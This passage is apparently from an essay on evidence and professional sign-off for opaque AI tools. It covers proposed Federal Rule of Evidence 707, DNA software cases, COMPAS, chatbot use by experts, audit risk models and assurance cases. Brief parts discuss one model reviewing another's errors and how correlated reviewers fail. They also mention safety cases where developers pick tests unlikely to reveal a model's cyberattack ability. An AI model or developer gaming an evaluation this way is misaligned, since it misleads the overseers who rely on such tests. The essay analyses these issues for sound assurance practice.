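Suppose a dispute over the audit client's revenue goes to trial, and the manager testifies that 300 contracts contain the clause because the tool flagged them. If the manager offers nothing more, the judge would probably exclude the opinion for the reason given in *Joiner*. Proof that the folder was complete would help with condition (b), a validation study with (c), and evidence that the client's contracts resemble the test contracts with (d). "More likely than not" is a lower standard than the reasonable assurance an audit aims at, because the judge decides only whether the jury may hear the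 evidence, and the other side can still challenge it.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a result that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

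In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. It would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

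Critics mostly argued that the rule was unnecessary or too broad. In a 13-page letter, the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, and argued that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence. The department has a stake in the rule because prosecutors would have to meet the new standard. But LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also considers the rule redundant.

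The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, pointed out in WLF (2026) that an ordinary computer printout is literally "machine-generated". The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared that the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others told the committee that the rule would favour the richer side, because parties would need expensive technical experts, or that lawyers would use it to cause delay.

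Furman reports that two supporters of the rule, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that AI results already reach courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony (American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

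WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) also argued that the rule's wording would allow more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered a similar criticism by writing that "the status quo already allows this". She seems right about the present law, since a party can already try to present a result through a technician. But more parties may try to get a result admitted without an expert once a rule describes how.

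One witness wanted the rule to define its own standards for machine opinions instead of borrowing language written for people (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). But Furman notes that the same AI result would then be held to different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

### The revised draft

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the text for further study, replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and adding a duty to give the other side reasonable notice. The new definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Read literally, the definition might include a forecasting formula in a spreadsheet.

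Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The most important change in the revised draft is that a party ordinarily has to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof that the data, the method and its application are sound. The draft committee note, which explains the rule to judges, mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

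The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing that its error rate is low, for example through validation studies. The note compares such a system to a human expert who relies mainly on experience and must show why that experience is a good enough basis for the opinion.

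An opaque contract tool could therefore be admissible under the draft, but its user would start at a disadvantage. The note gives no figure for a low error rate. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, so a 5% miss rate on clean digital files would do little to support using the tool in a dispute about scanned contracts.

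Judges would also consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. The audit firm could prepare for most of these questions by freezing the model version and keeping logs. Judges would also ask whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system, for instance through research licences. A firm that rents a commercial model may have no right to grant that access. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the developers of many forensic tools are reluctant to disclose their methods.

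The note acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine a program and suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect a warning to be enough.

### The October 2026 meeting

The committee next took up the draft on 15 October in Boston, where it heard panels of experts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and it mentions no vote. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

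The meeting therefore seems to have left the rule unresolved and somewhat less likely to be adopted. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, judges must apply the existing rules, as they have for years with DNA analysis software.

### What DNA-mixture software computes

A forensic laboratory looks at about 20 places on the genome where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. Everyone has two versions of each place, one from each parent, so a clean sample from one person gives one or two peaks on a chart at each place. A swab from a gun that three people have handled can give up to six, and some may overlap. Peaks from someone who left very little DNA may be missing, and the process of copying the DNA also creates false peaks. Analysts used to rely heavily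 on their own judgement about which peaks were real.

Programs such as TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which government laboratories in New Zealand and Australia developed, try out a very large number of possible combinations of contributors. They calculate how well each combination explains the heights of the peaks, and then report a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(peaks, if the suspect contributed) / P(peaks, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

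Suppose that at one place the program gives an 80% probability that the unknown contributor has the same two versions as the suspect, and that 4% of the population has that pair. The ratio for this place is 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. The programs multiply the ratios for the different places, so ten places with a ratio of 20 each would give a combined ratio of about ten trillion. The odds that the suspect contributed depend on both this combined ratio and the other evidence in the case.

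A laboratory can test such a program on mixtures from known people. If the program's model is right, comparisons with people who did not contribute should give a ratio of x or more at most once in x comparisons. Several thousand comparisons are enough to check a ratio of 1,000, but no laboratory could run enough to check a ratio of ten trillion.

Two tested programs can also give very different ratios for the same sample. William Thompson (2023) describes a federal case in which both STRmix and TrueAllele favoured the view that the suspect had *not* contributed DNA. The ratio for that view was 24 from STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million from TrueAllele. A study that checks only whether a program favours the correct view would score both as correct.

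### The science advisers' report

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology asked whether methods like this were scientifically valid. The council distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if appropriate studies show that it is repeatable and accurate, and measure how accurate it is. It has validity as applied if the examiner can carry it out properly and did so in the case at hand. The council insisted that experience and good professional practice cannot replace measured error rates.

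The council found that subjective analysis of complex DNA mixtures lacked foundational validity. It considered the programs a major improvement, but thought the published evidence supported them only for mixtures of up to three people in which each person supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It also wanted more studies by groups independent of the developers.

Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues (2018) responded with STRmix results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 DNA mixtures from three to six people. The test was much broader, but STRmix's developers were among the authors. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the programs were.

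American courts have mostly admitted the programs' results anyway. But in *People v. Hillary*, a 2016 New York murder trial, the judge excluded a STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation. A general record of accuracy was not enough without evidence that the program worked with that laboratory's equipment and procedures.

### The fight over source code

Defendants have also asked to see the programs' source code. In *United States v. Johnson* (2016), Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the committee considering Rule 707, ordered New York City's laboratory to give the defence the code for its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program discarded data from some places on the genome under certain conditions. ProPublica reported in 2017 that this could affect the ratio without users knowing.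 The laboratory defended the program, and Adams's finding does not show that any particular ratio was badly wrong.

The leading appellate decision is *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021). The software TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to DNA on items, including a ski mask, that police recovered after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers wanted the code to contest whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial. Its developer, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection on strict terms: the defense expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if the code leaked. The prosecution argued that the validation studies were enough, and that reading the 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

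The appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material. The disclosure also covered records of the program's design, testing, faults and changes. The judges were concerned that people with an interest in TrueAllele had written many of the studies. They also noted coding faults found in other programs, including one in STRmix that affected 60 cases in Queensland. The court did not find a fault in TrueAllele or rule that the program was unreliable.

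Access to the code lets the defence check whether the program does the calculation its developers describe. A validation study can miss a step that runs only in unusual conditions, because the test samples may never trigger it. Records of changes can also show whether the version used in the case differs from the one in the study. Adams's discovery is good evidence that these checks find things that testing misses. But reading the code can't establish how often the program errs on real mixtures, so validation is still needed.

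The same order would help much less with a language model, because a programmer can't read its weights the way they could read TrueAllele's code. Someone contesting the contract tool would learn more by running their own contracts through the exact version used. The tool's prompt, test results and record of past errors would also be useful.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to set aside his prison sentence partly because of COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Rudin criticises. He had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years. The developer treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighted his answers.

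The rules on expert evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016) argued that the secrecy of the method behind his COMPAS score violated his right to due process. The court rejected this argument because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. Wisconsin judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must warn that the method is secret, that the score rests on group data, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raise concerns about its treatment of minorities.

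Loomis could find errors in the information about his past, but he could not tell whether the formula was flawed. Judges who read the warnings must decide how much to discount the score, but they lack the information to do so. Justice Shirley Abrahamson acknowledged in a separate opinion that the court had trouble understanding how COMPAS works. Requiring a local validation study before anyone used the score would have addressed one of the court's concerns without revealing the formula.

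### Experts who use chatbots

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, a financial expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his figures. He could not remember his prompts, name the sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot on several court computers what $250,000 invested in a certain fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63, and a little more than $951,000.

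These answers differ by only about 0.3%, but an ordinary spreadsheet would give the same answer every time, and the other side could inspect each step. The judge also found the expert's damages calculation unreliable for reasons besides the chatbot's use. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing, since New York still uses that older test. *Weber* is a trial-level decision, so it does not bind other courts.

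An expert who keeps their AI prompts may have to hand them over. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a magistrate judge treated an expert's prompts as part of her methodology and ordered their disclosure. The order is on hold while the district judge reviews it. In a Texas case about a deadly factory explosion, an engineer hired by 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition. The history included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later put 30% of the fault on 3M, although nobody can tell how much the chat history influenced that decision.

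Such records are useful even if no one can explain the model's answer, because they show what the expert wanted the model to conclude. An Ontario rules committee has proposed requiring parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### Explaining an automated credit decision

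European data protection law gives people affected by certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

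A lender can produce that kind of explanation for an opaque model by rerunning it. If the model refuses an applicant with an income of €30,000 and accepts the same application with €35,000, the lender can truthfully report that the higher income would have changed the decision. This is safer than a SHAP chart, which may not predict what would happen if the income changed. The lender has to keep the version of the model that made the decision. Many other changes might also have reversed the decision, and a single example could leave out the one the applicant most needs to know about.

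Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that national law may not automatically exclude access when a company claims a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

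## What combination of checks would be enough for a professional to sign?

None of these rules or court decisions sets an error rate below which a professional may sign. The manager in the contract example still has to decide how much checking is enough, and that depends mostly on a few facts about the case.

One factor is how much harm an error would do. In ISAE 3000, the IAASB reasons that people generally need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would hurt them more. A tool that only suggests which contracts to read first can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, but one that clears contracts nobody will open again needs much better evidence. It also matters whether anyone can correct the error later. A surgeon can't undo the removal of the wrong kidney, whereas a client that booked revenue in the wrong year can restate its accounts, although a lender may have relied on them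 in the meantime.

Checkable support, such as a quoted clause, reduces the need for other evidence. When there is none, as with the unflagged contracts, the reviewer relies more on validation, so it matters more how closely the test cases resemble the case at hand. The reviewer also has to ask whether the checks are independent, because two checks that fail on the same contracts give little more assurance than one.

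The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), which defines the aims of an audit, does not allow auditors to skip a procedure that has no alternative, or settle for unpersuasive evidence, just because the work is difficult, slow or expensive. A firm that can't afford to read 1,000 contracts has to find equally good evidence or limit what it claims.

### The audit risk model

ISA 200 splits the first factor in the simple audit risk formula, the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement, into two parts:

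audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone the figures are to error before anyone checks them. Here it is the chance that the client's staff overlook rejection clauses and book a material amount of revenue too early. Control risk is the chance that the client's own checks don't prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. The auditor directly influences only detection risk, and has to lower it when the other two are high.

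Where an AI tool fits in this formula depends on who runs it. If the client uses the tool to find rejection clauses, it is one of the client's controls and affects control risk. If the audit firm runs it, the tool affects detection risk.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk further:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that analytical procedures and other relevant tests miss the error, and TD is the risk that the detailed testing of individual items misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and puts control risk at 50% and AP at 30%. Then

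TD = 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%

so the detailed testing can have a one-in-three chance of missing a material error. If the auditor can rely on nothing else, that chance has to be 5%. The PCAOB warns that the model leaves out some factors and is only a planning aid.

The PCAOB defines AP as the risk that analytical procedures miss an error, given that the client's controls missed it, and TD as the risk that tests of details miss it, given that all the earlier checks did. With these definitions, multiplying the risks is correct even if the checks tend to fail together. If they do, using each check's ordinary failure rate instead gives the wrong result. The appendix makes this mistake easier by also calling the factors "independent risks".

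### When two checks miss the same clauses

The same reasoning applies to individual clauses. The share that gets past both checks is

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(second check misses, given that the tool missed)

Suppose the tool misses 5% of the relevant clauses, and a second check of every contract misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the second check also misses 20% of the clauses that the tool missed, so both miss 1% of the relevant clauses. But if the second check has trouble with the same kinds of clause and misses 70% of those the tool missed, both miss 3.5%. If the client has about 316 contracts with the clause, as estimated from the validation study, the tool alone would miss 16 of them. Adding the second check would reduce that to three in the first case and 11 in the second.

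The second check has the same overall score in both cases, and it doesn't take a strong connection between the errors to produce the worse one. If a and b are the two overall miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ √[a(1 − a) b(1 − b)]

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, a correlation of about 0.29 is enough to raise the result from 1% to 3.5%.

Adding more checks of the same kind may not help. If no text-reading program can detect handwritten amendments, one person with the paper files could find amendments that ten such programs would miss.

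Unlike a second check of every contract, a random sample is useful mainly for estimating how many missed clauses remain. Reading 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged contracts would find only about a tenth of the missed clauses.

### How different does the second reviewer have to be?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) proposes four kinds of independence for a model that reviews another model's work. The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has not reviewed the work before, is not subordinate to the model that did it, and is a different model.

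Song tested this on 30 items (software, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of those reviews with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, a useful gain that still left 43% of the errors undetected. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

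Reviews by different models still found some of the same errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52.2% when the same model produced them and 37% to 46% when different models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture. An audit firm that wants a second model should therefore check who made it and what it is built on, since two products with different names may share a model.

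Song's study is a single-author preprint, and the errors it tested were planted. In one set of reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded them. A firm that relies on a second model should save the raw output in its audit file, or it may be unable to show later that the review took place.

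### Completing the contract file

The manager originally stated that 300 contracts contain the clause and the other 9,700 do not. The validation study gives a good reason to look at poor scans first, since the tool found only 55% of the clauses in them.

Suppose 500 of the unflagged contracts are poor scans. The team reads them all and finds eight more with the clause, so the original statement was false. It also reads the 200 largest of the other unflagged contracts, every one worth £50,000 or more, and finds none with the clause. That leaves 9,000 unflagged contracts unread.

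The team draws 1,000 of these 9,000 contracts at random. A colleague mixes in 50 contracts known to contain the clause, without telling the readers which ones they are or what the tool decided. The readers find the clause in 45 of the 50 and in none of the other 1,000. If they recognise 90% of clauses, each contract the tool missed has a 0.9 × 1,000/9,000 = 10% chance of being found. The chance of finding none of K such contracts is about 0.9^K, which falls below 5% at K = 29, so up to 28 could remain. The readers' true recognition rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, which would raise the limit to 33.

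All the remaining contracts are worth less than £50,000, so 33 of them could change revenue by at most £1.65 million. Suppose the firm has decided it can tolerate a £2 million error in this part of the audit. The evidence is then just about enough, provided errors found elsewhere don't push the total above the amount that would matter to readers of the accounts.

| Evidence on file | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
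|---|---|---|
| Contracts matched to customers in the sales ledger; replies from a sample of customers; the client's written statement that it supplied every amendment | The folder is complete | Side agreements that the client and customer both conceal |
| Notes from reading all 300 flagged contracts and their amendments | All 300 contain the clause | A misreading |
| Notes from reading 500 poor scans and the 200 largest other contracts | Eight more contain it | A clause the readers overlooked |
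| The validation study, with the model version and prompt | The tool misses few clauses in ordinary digital files | This client's contracts may be unlike those in the study |
| The random sample and the results for the 50 planted contracts | At most 33 contracts remain, at 95% confidence | The planted clauses may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Logs of the files the tool opened | The tool received every page | The tool may have misread a page |

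The client's written statement is necessary but weak evidence. Under ISAE 3000, such statements can't replace other evidence that the practitioner could reasonably expect to get.

The validation study suggests that far fewer than 33 contracts remain. The tool missed one of 180 clauses in digital files, which would imply about two misses here and probably no more than nine. But this estimate assumes that the client's contracts resemble the test contracts. It is safer to base the signed limit on the sample, which came from the client's own files, and use the study to confirm that the limit is cautious.

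The manager could then honestly sign something like this:

> In our opinion, the attached list of 308 sales contracts with a clause that changes when revenue may be booked is complete and accurate in all material respects. We read all 308 contracts, but not every other contract. From a random sample, we estimate with 95% confidence that the list omits no more than 33 contracts, each worth less than £50,000. We used a language-model tool to select contracts for reading and are responsible for the result.

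The first sentence has the positive form that reasonable assurance requires, and the rest explains the work behind it. The last sentence follows the rule in ISAE 3000 that mentioning an outside expert must not imply that the practitioner is less responsible. The manager could not sign a statement that the other 9,692 contracts contain no such clause, or that nothing improper influenced the tool, but neither statement is necessary to support the revenue figure.

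The team has read 2,050 contracts, which takes about 680 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with about 3,300 hours for all 10,000. The tool saves most of the work, though much less than if the manager accepted its answers without checking them.

The tolerable error rate has to suit the task. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 tests of a company's controls can accept that the failure rate is probably no higher than 5%. Among the unflagged contracts, a 5% error rate would mean 485 misses, more than the number of contracts the tool flagged. When the thing being searched for is rare, a low error rate across all contracts can still mean that the tool missed most instances of it.

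### The same tool with a ten-year forecast

Now suppose the tool reads the same 10,000 contracts but forecasts the client's losses over the next ten years from customers who don't pay. The firm uses the same model, keeps the same logs and has the same careful readers check the work.

The losses haven't happened yet, so reading the contracts can confirm only the forecast's inputs, such as the amounts owed and the payment dates. A second forecaster can produce another figure, but will probably rely on much the same economic history.

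Validation is no easier, because 30 years of records give the firm only three separate ten-year periods on which to test the tool. Even if all three forecasts were close, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence (because 0.37³ is about 0.05). Having data on thousands of customers doesn't make up for this, since one recession can affect nearly all of them at once. A language model's training data also includes accounts of past recessions, so asking it to forecast the losses from 2006 onwards is not a fair test.

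| | Contract search | Ten-year loss forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Revenue in the wrong period, up to a calculable limit | Possibly large, with no firm limit |
| Checkable support | The text of each contract | Inputs and arithmetic only |
| Closeness to validated cases | 2,000 similar contracts | Three past decades, in different conditions |
| Independence of checks | A person can read the contract without the tool | Other forecasters use much the same history |
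| Chance to correct an error | Often in the next accounts | Annual updates, possibly after a lender has committed its money |

Auditing standards treat forecasts differently, even when people make them. ISAE 3400, the IAASB's standard on prospective financial information, states that an auditor can't give an opinion on whether the forecast results will be achieved. The auditor ordinarily gives only moderate assurance on the assumptions, reporting that nothing suggests they are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. The auditor can give a positive opinion that management properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions, and must warn that actual results are likely to differ.

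ISAE 3400 also limits a forecast to the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. A relatively long period might be reasonable for a company whose only business is a property on a long lease. A ten-year forecast of losses from thousands of customers would be much harder to defend.

Opacity causes a problem here that it didn't cause in the contract search. A reviewer under ISAE 3400 examines the assumptions and recalculates the forecast from them. If a language model produces a figure of £40 million directly, there may be no stated assumptions to examine, and any it writes afterwards may not be the ones it used. The firm could instead have the model propose assumptions about default rates, unemployment and recoveries, and calculate the forecast from them in an ordinary spreadsheet. Reviewers could then challenge each assumption and see how much the total changes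 if unemployment rises by two points, though this wouldn't make the forecast any more likely to be right.

Auditors can't avoid all predictions, because ordinary accounts contain estimates of future losses. ISA 200 states that more auditing can't eliminate the inherent variability of some figures, and it requires auditors to consider whether accounting estimates are reasonable. An auditor needs much weaker evidence to sign that an estimate is reasonable than to promise what the outcome will be.

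### When the evidence falls short

A professional who lacks the evidence for a statement can still make a narrower one. The manager could sign a statement saying only that the 308 contracts contain the clause. That would be true and well supported, but of little use to someone who needs to know whether the list is complete. ISAE 3000 also allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of the same information, with different levels of assurance. A firm could give reasonable assurance that the listed contracts belong on the list, and limited assurance on whether the list is complete. Limited assurance still requires enough work to be meaningful, so the firm couldn't use it to cover contracts it had hardly examined.

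The professional can also get the evidence another way, such as by having people read the scans if the tool can't. Under ISAE 3000, being unable to carry out one procedure is not a scope limitation if other procedures provide enough evidence. Being unable to follow the tool's reasoning is therefore not a scope limitation in itself.

A scope limitation exists when the practitioner can't get enough good evidence by any available means. The cause may be outside anyone's control, such as a fire that destroyed the contracts, or it may be the timing of the work. The client may also refuse access, which could lead the practitioner to reconsider the engagement's risk or whether to continue. For any scope limitation, the IAASB requires a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or, where the law allows, withdrawal, depending on how far the problem could reach.

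If the client has lost the contracts for one small product line, and the possible effect is material but confined to that line, the practitioner can give a qualified conclusion, which covers everything "except for" those contracts. If the client can't produce the amendments to any of its contracts, the possible effect is pervasive, and the practitioner disclaims a conclusion, explaining that there was not enough evidence to form one. In an audit of accounts, ISA 200 similarly requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw if a qualified opinion would not be enough for the people relying on it.

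Disclosing a limitation only helps if the conclusion reflects it. Under ISAE 3000, additional information in a report must be clearly separate from the conclusion and must not seem to weaken it. A firm therefore can't give a clean opinion and add a note that its AI tool may have made mistakes. If the possible mistakes are material, the conclusion should reflect them.

A firm that chose an opaque tool would also have a poor excuse if the original contracts were still available. But if the client's own system produced the figures and the system's supplier refuses to allow testing, the auditor might have no practical way to get the evidence.

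Occasionally, a professional may have enough evidence on each part of an analysis but not enough to sign off on the whole. The IAASB's *ISA 705 Revised* requires auditors to disclaim an opinion in "extremely rare" cases where they have adequate evidence on each of several uncertainties but can't form an opinion because of how those uncertainties might interact. Long chains of AI components could conceivably create such cases if a firm has tested each component separately but nobody knows how an error in one affects the rest.

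ISAE 3000 remains in force. The IAASB has adopted narrow amendments on the use of outside experts, which apply to assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

### Assurance cases

A file of tests, samples and logs doesn't by itself show why that evidence supports the signed conclusion. Engineers set out the argument for this in an assurance case. The best-known kind is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Developers of safety-critical systems in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings use safety cases, and researchers have proposed them for advanced AI systems.

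An assurance case starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. It can also record reasons why a claim might be false, which engineers call defeaters. Part of the contract file might look like this:

- **Claim:** The clauses missing from the list could move no more than £2 million of revenue.
  - At most 33 contracts are missing. *Evidence:* the random sample. *Defeater:* the readers may miss more real clauses than planted ones.
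  - Each of them is worth less than £50,000. *Evidence:* the sales ledger. *Defeater:* the ledger may split one large contract into several small ones.

The first defeater shows how fragile the conclusion is. If the readers recognise only half of the real clauses, up to 52 contracts could be missing, and these could move £2.6 million. The firm should therefore plant contracts that the tool or its reviewers missed in earlier audits. If it has too few, it should read a larger sample.

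The format also helps the experienced auditor for whom the firm keeps the file see which conclusions depend on the validation study and would need to be reviewed again if the supplier changed the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists maintenance throughout a system's life as a feature of safety cases.

Critics worry that people write assurance cases to defend a decision they have already made. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may look for the strongest argument that their system is safe instead of judging it impartially. For example, a developer arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might test it on tasks that are unlikely to reveal that ability. An audit firm that has paid for a contract tool has a similar incentive to test it on tidy contracts. The paper also argues that cases for advanced AI will be so complex that doubts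 will remain about whether they are complete.

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case. He found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

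Some researchers have tried to calculate an overall level of confidence from the parts of an assurance case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed such methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. The firm should therefore be careful about attaching a single probability to the whole contract file. The 95% accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the client withheld contracts or that the planted clauses were too easy.

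A partial remedy for the bias is to give the file to someone who gains nothing from the tool's approval and ask them to find a contract missing from the list. A reviewer usually checks whether the file supports its conclusion, and can easily overlook what the file leaves out. A reviewer looking for a missing contract has a reason to search outside the file, for instance in the client's record of returned goods.
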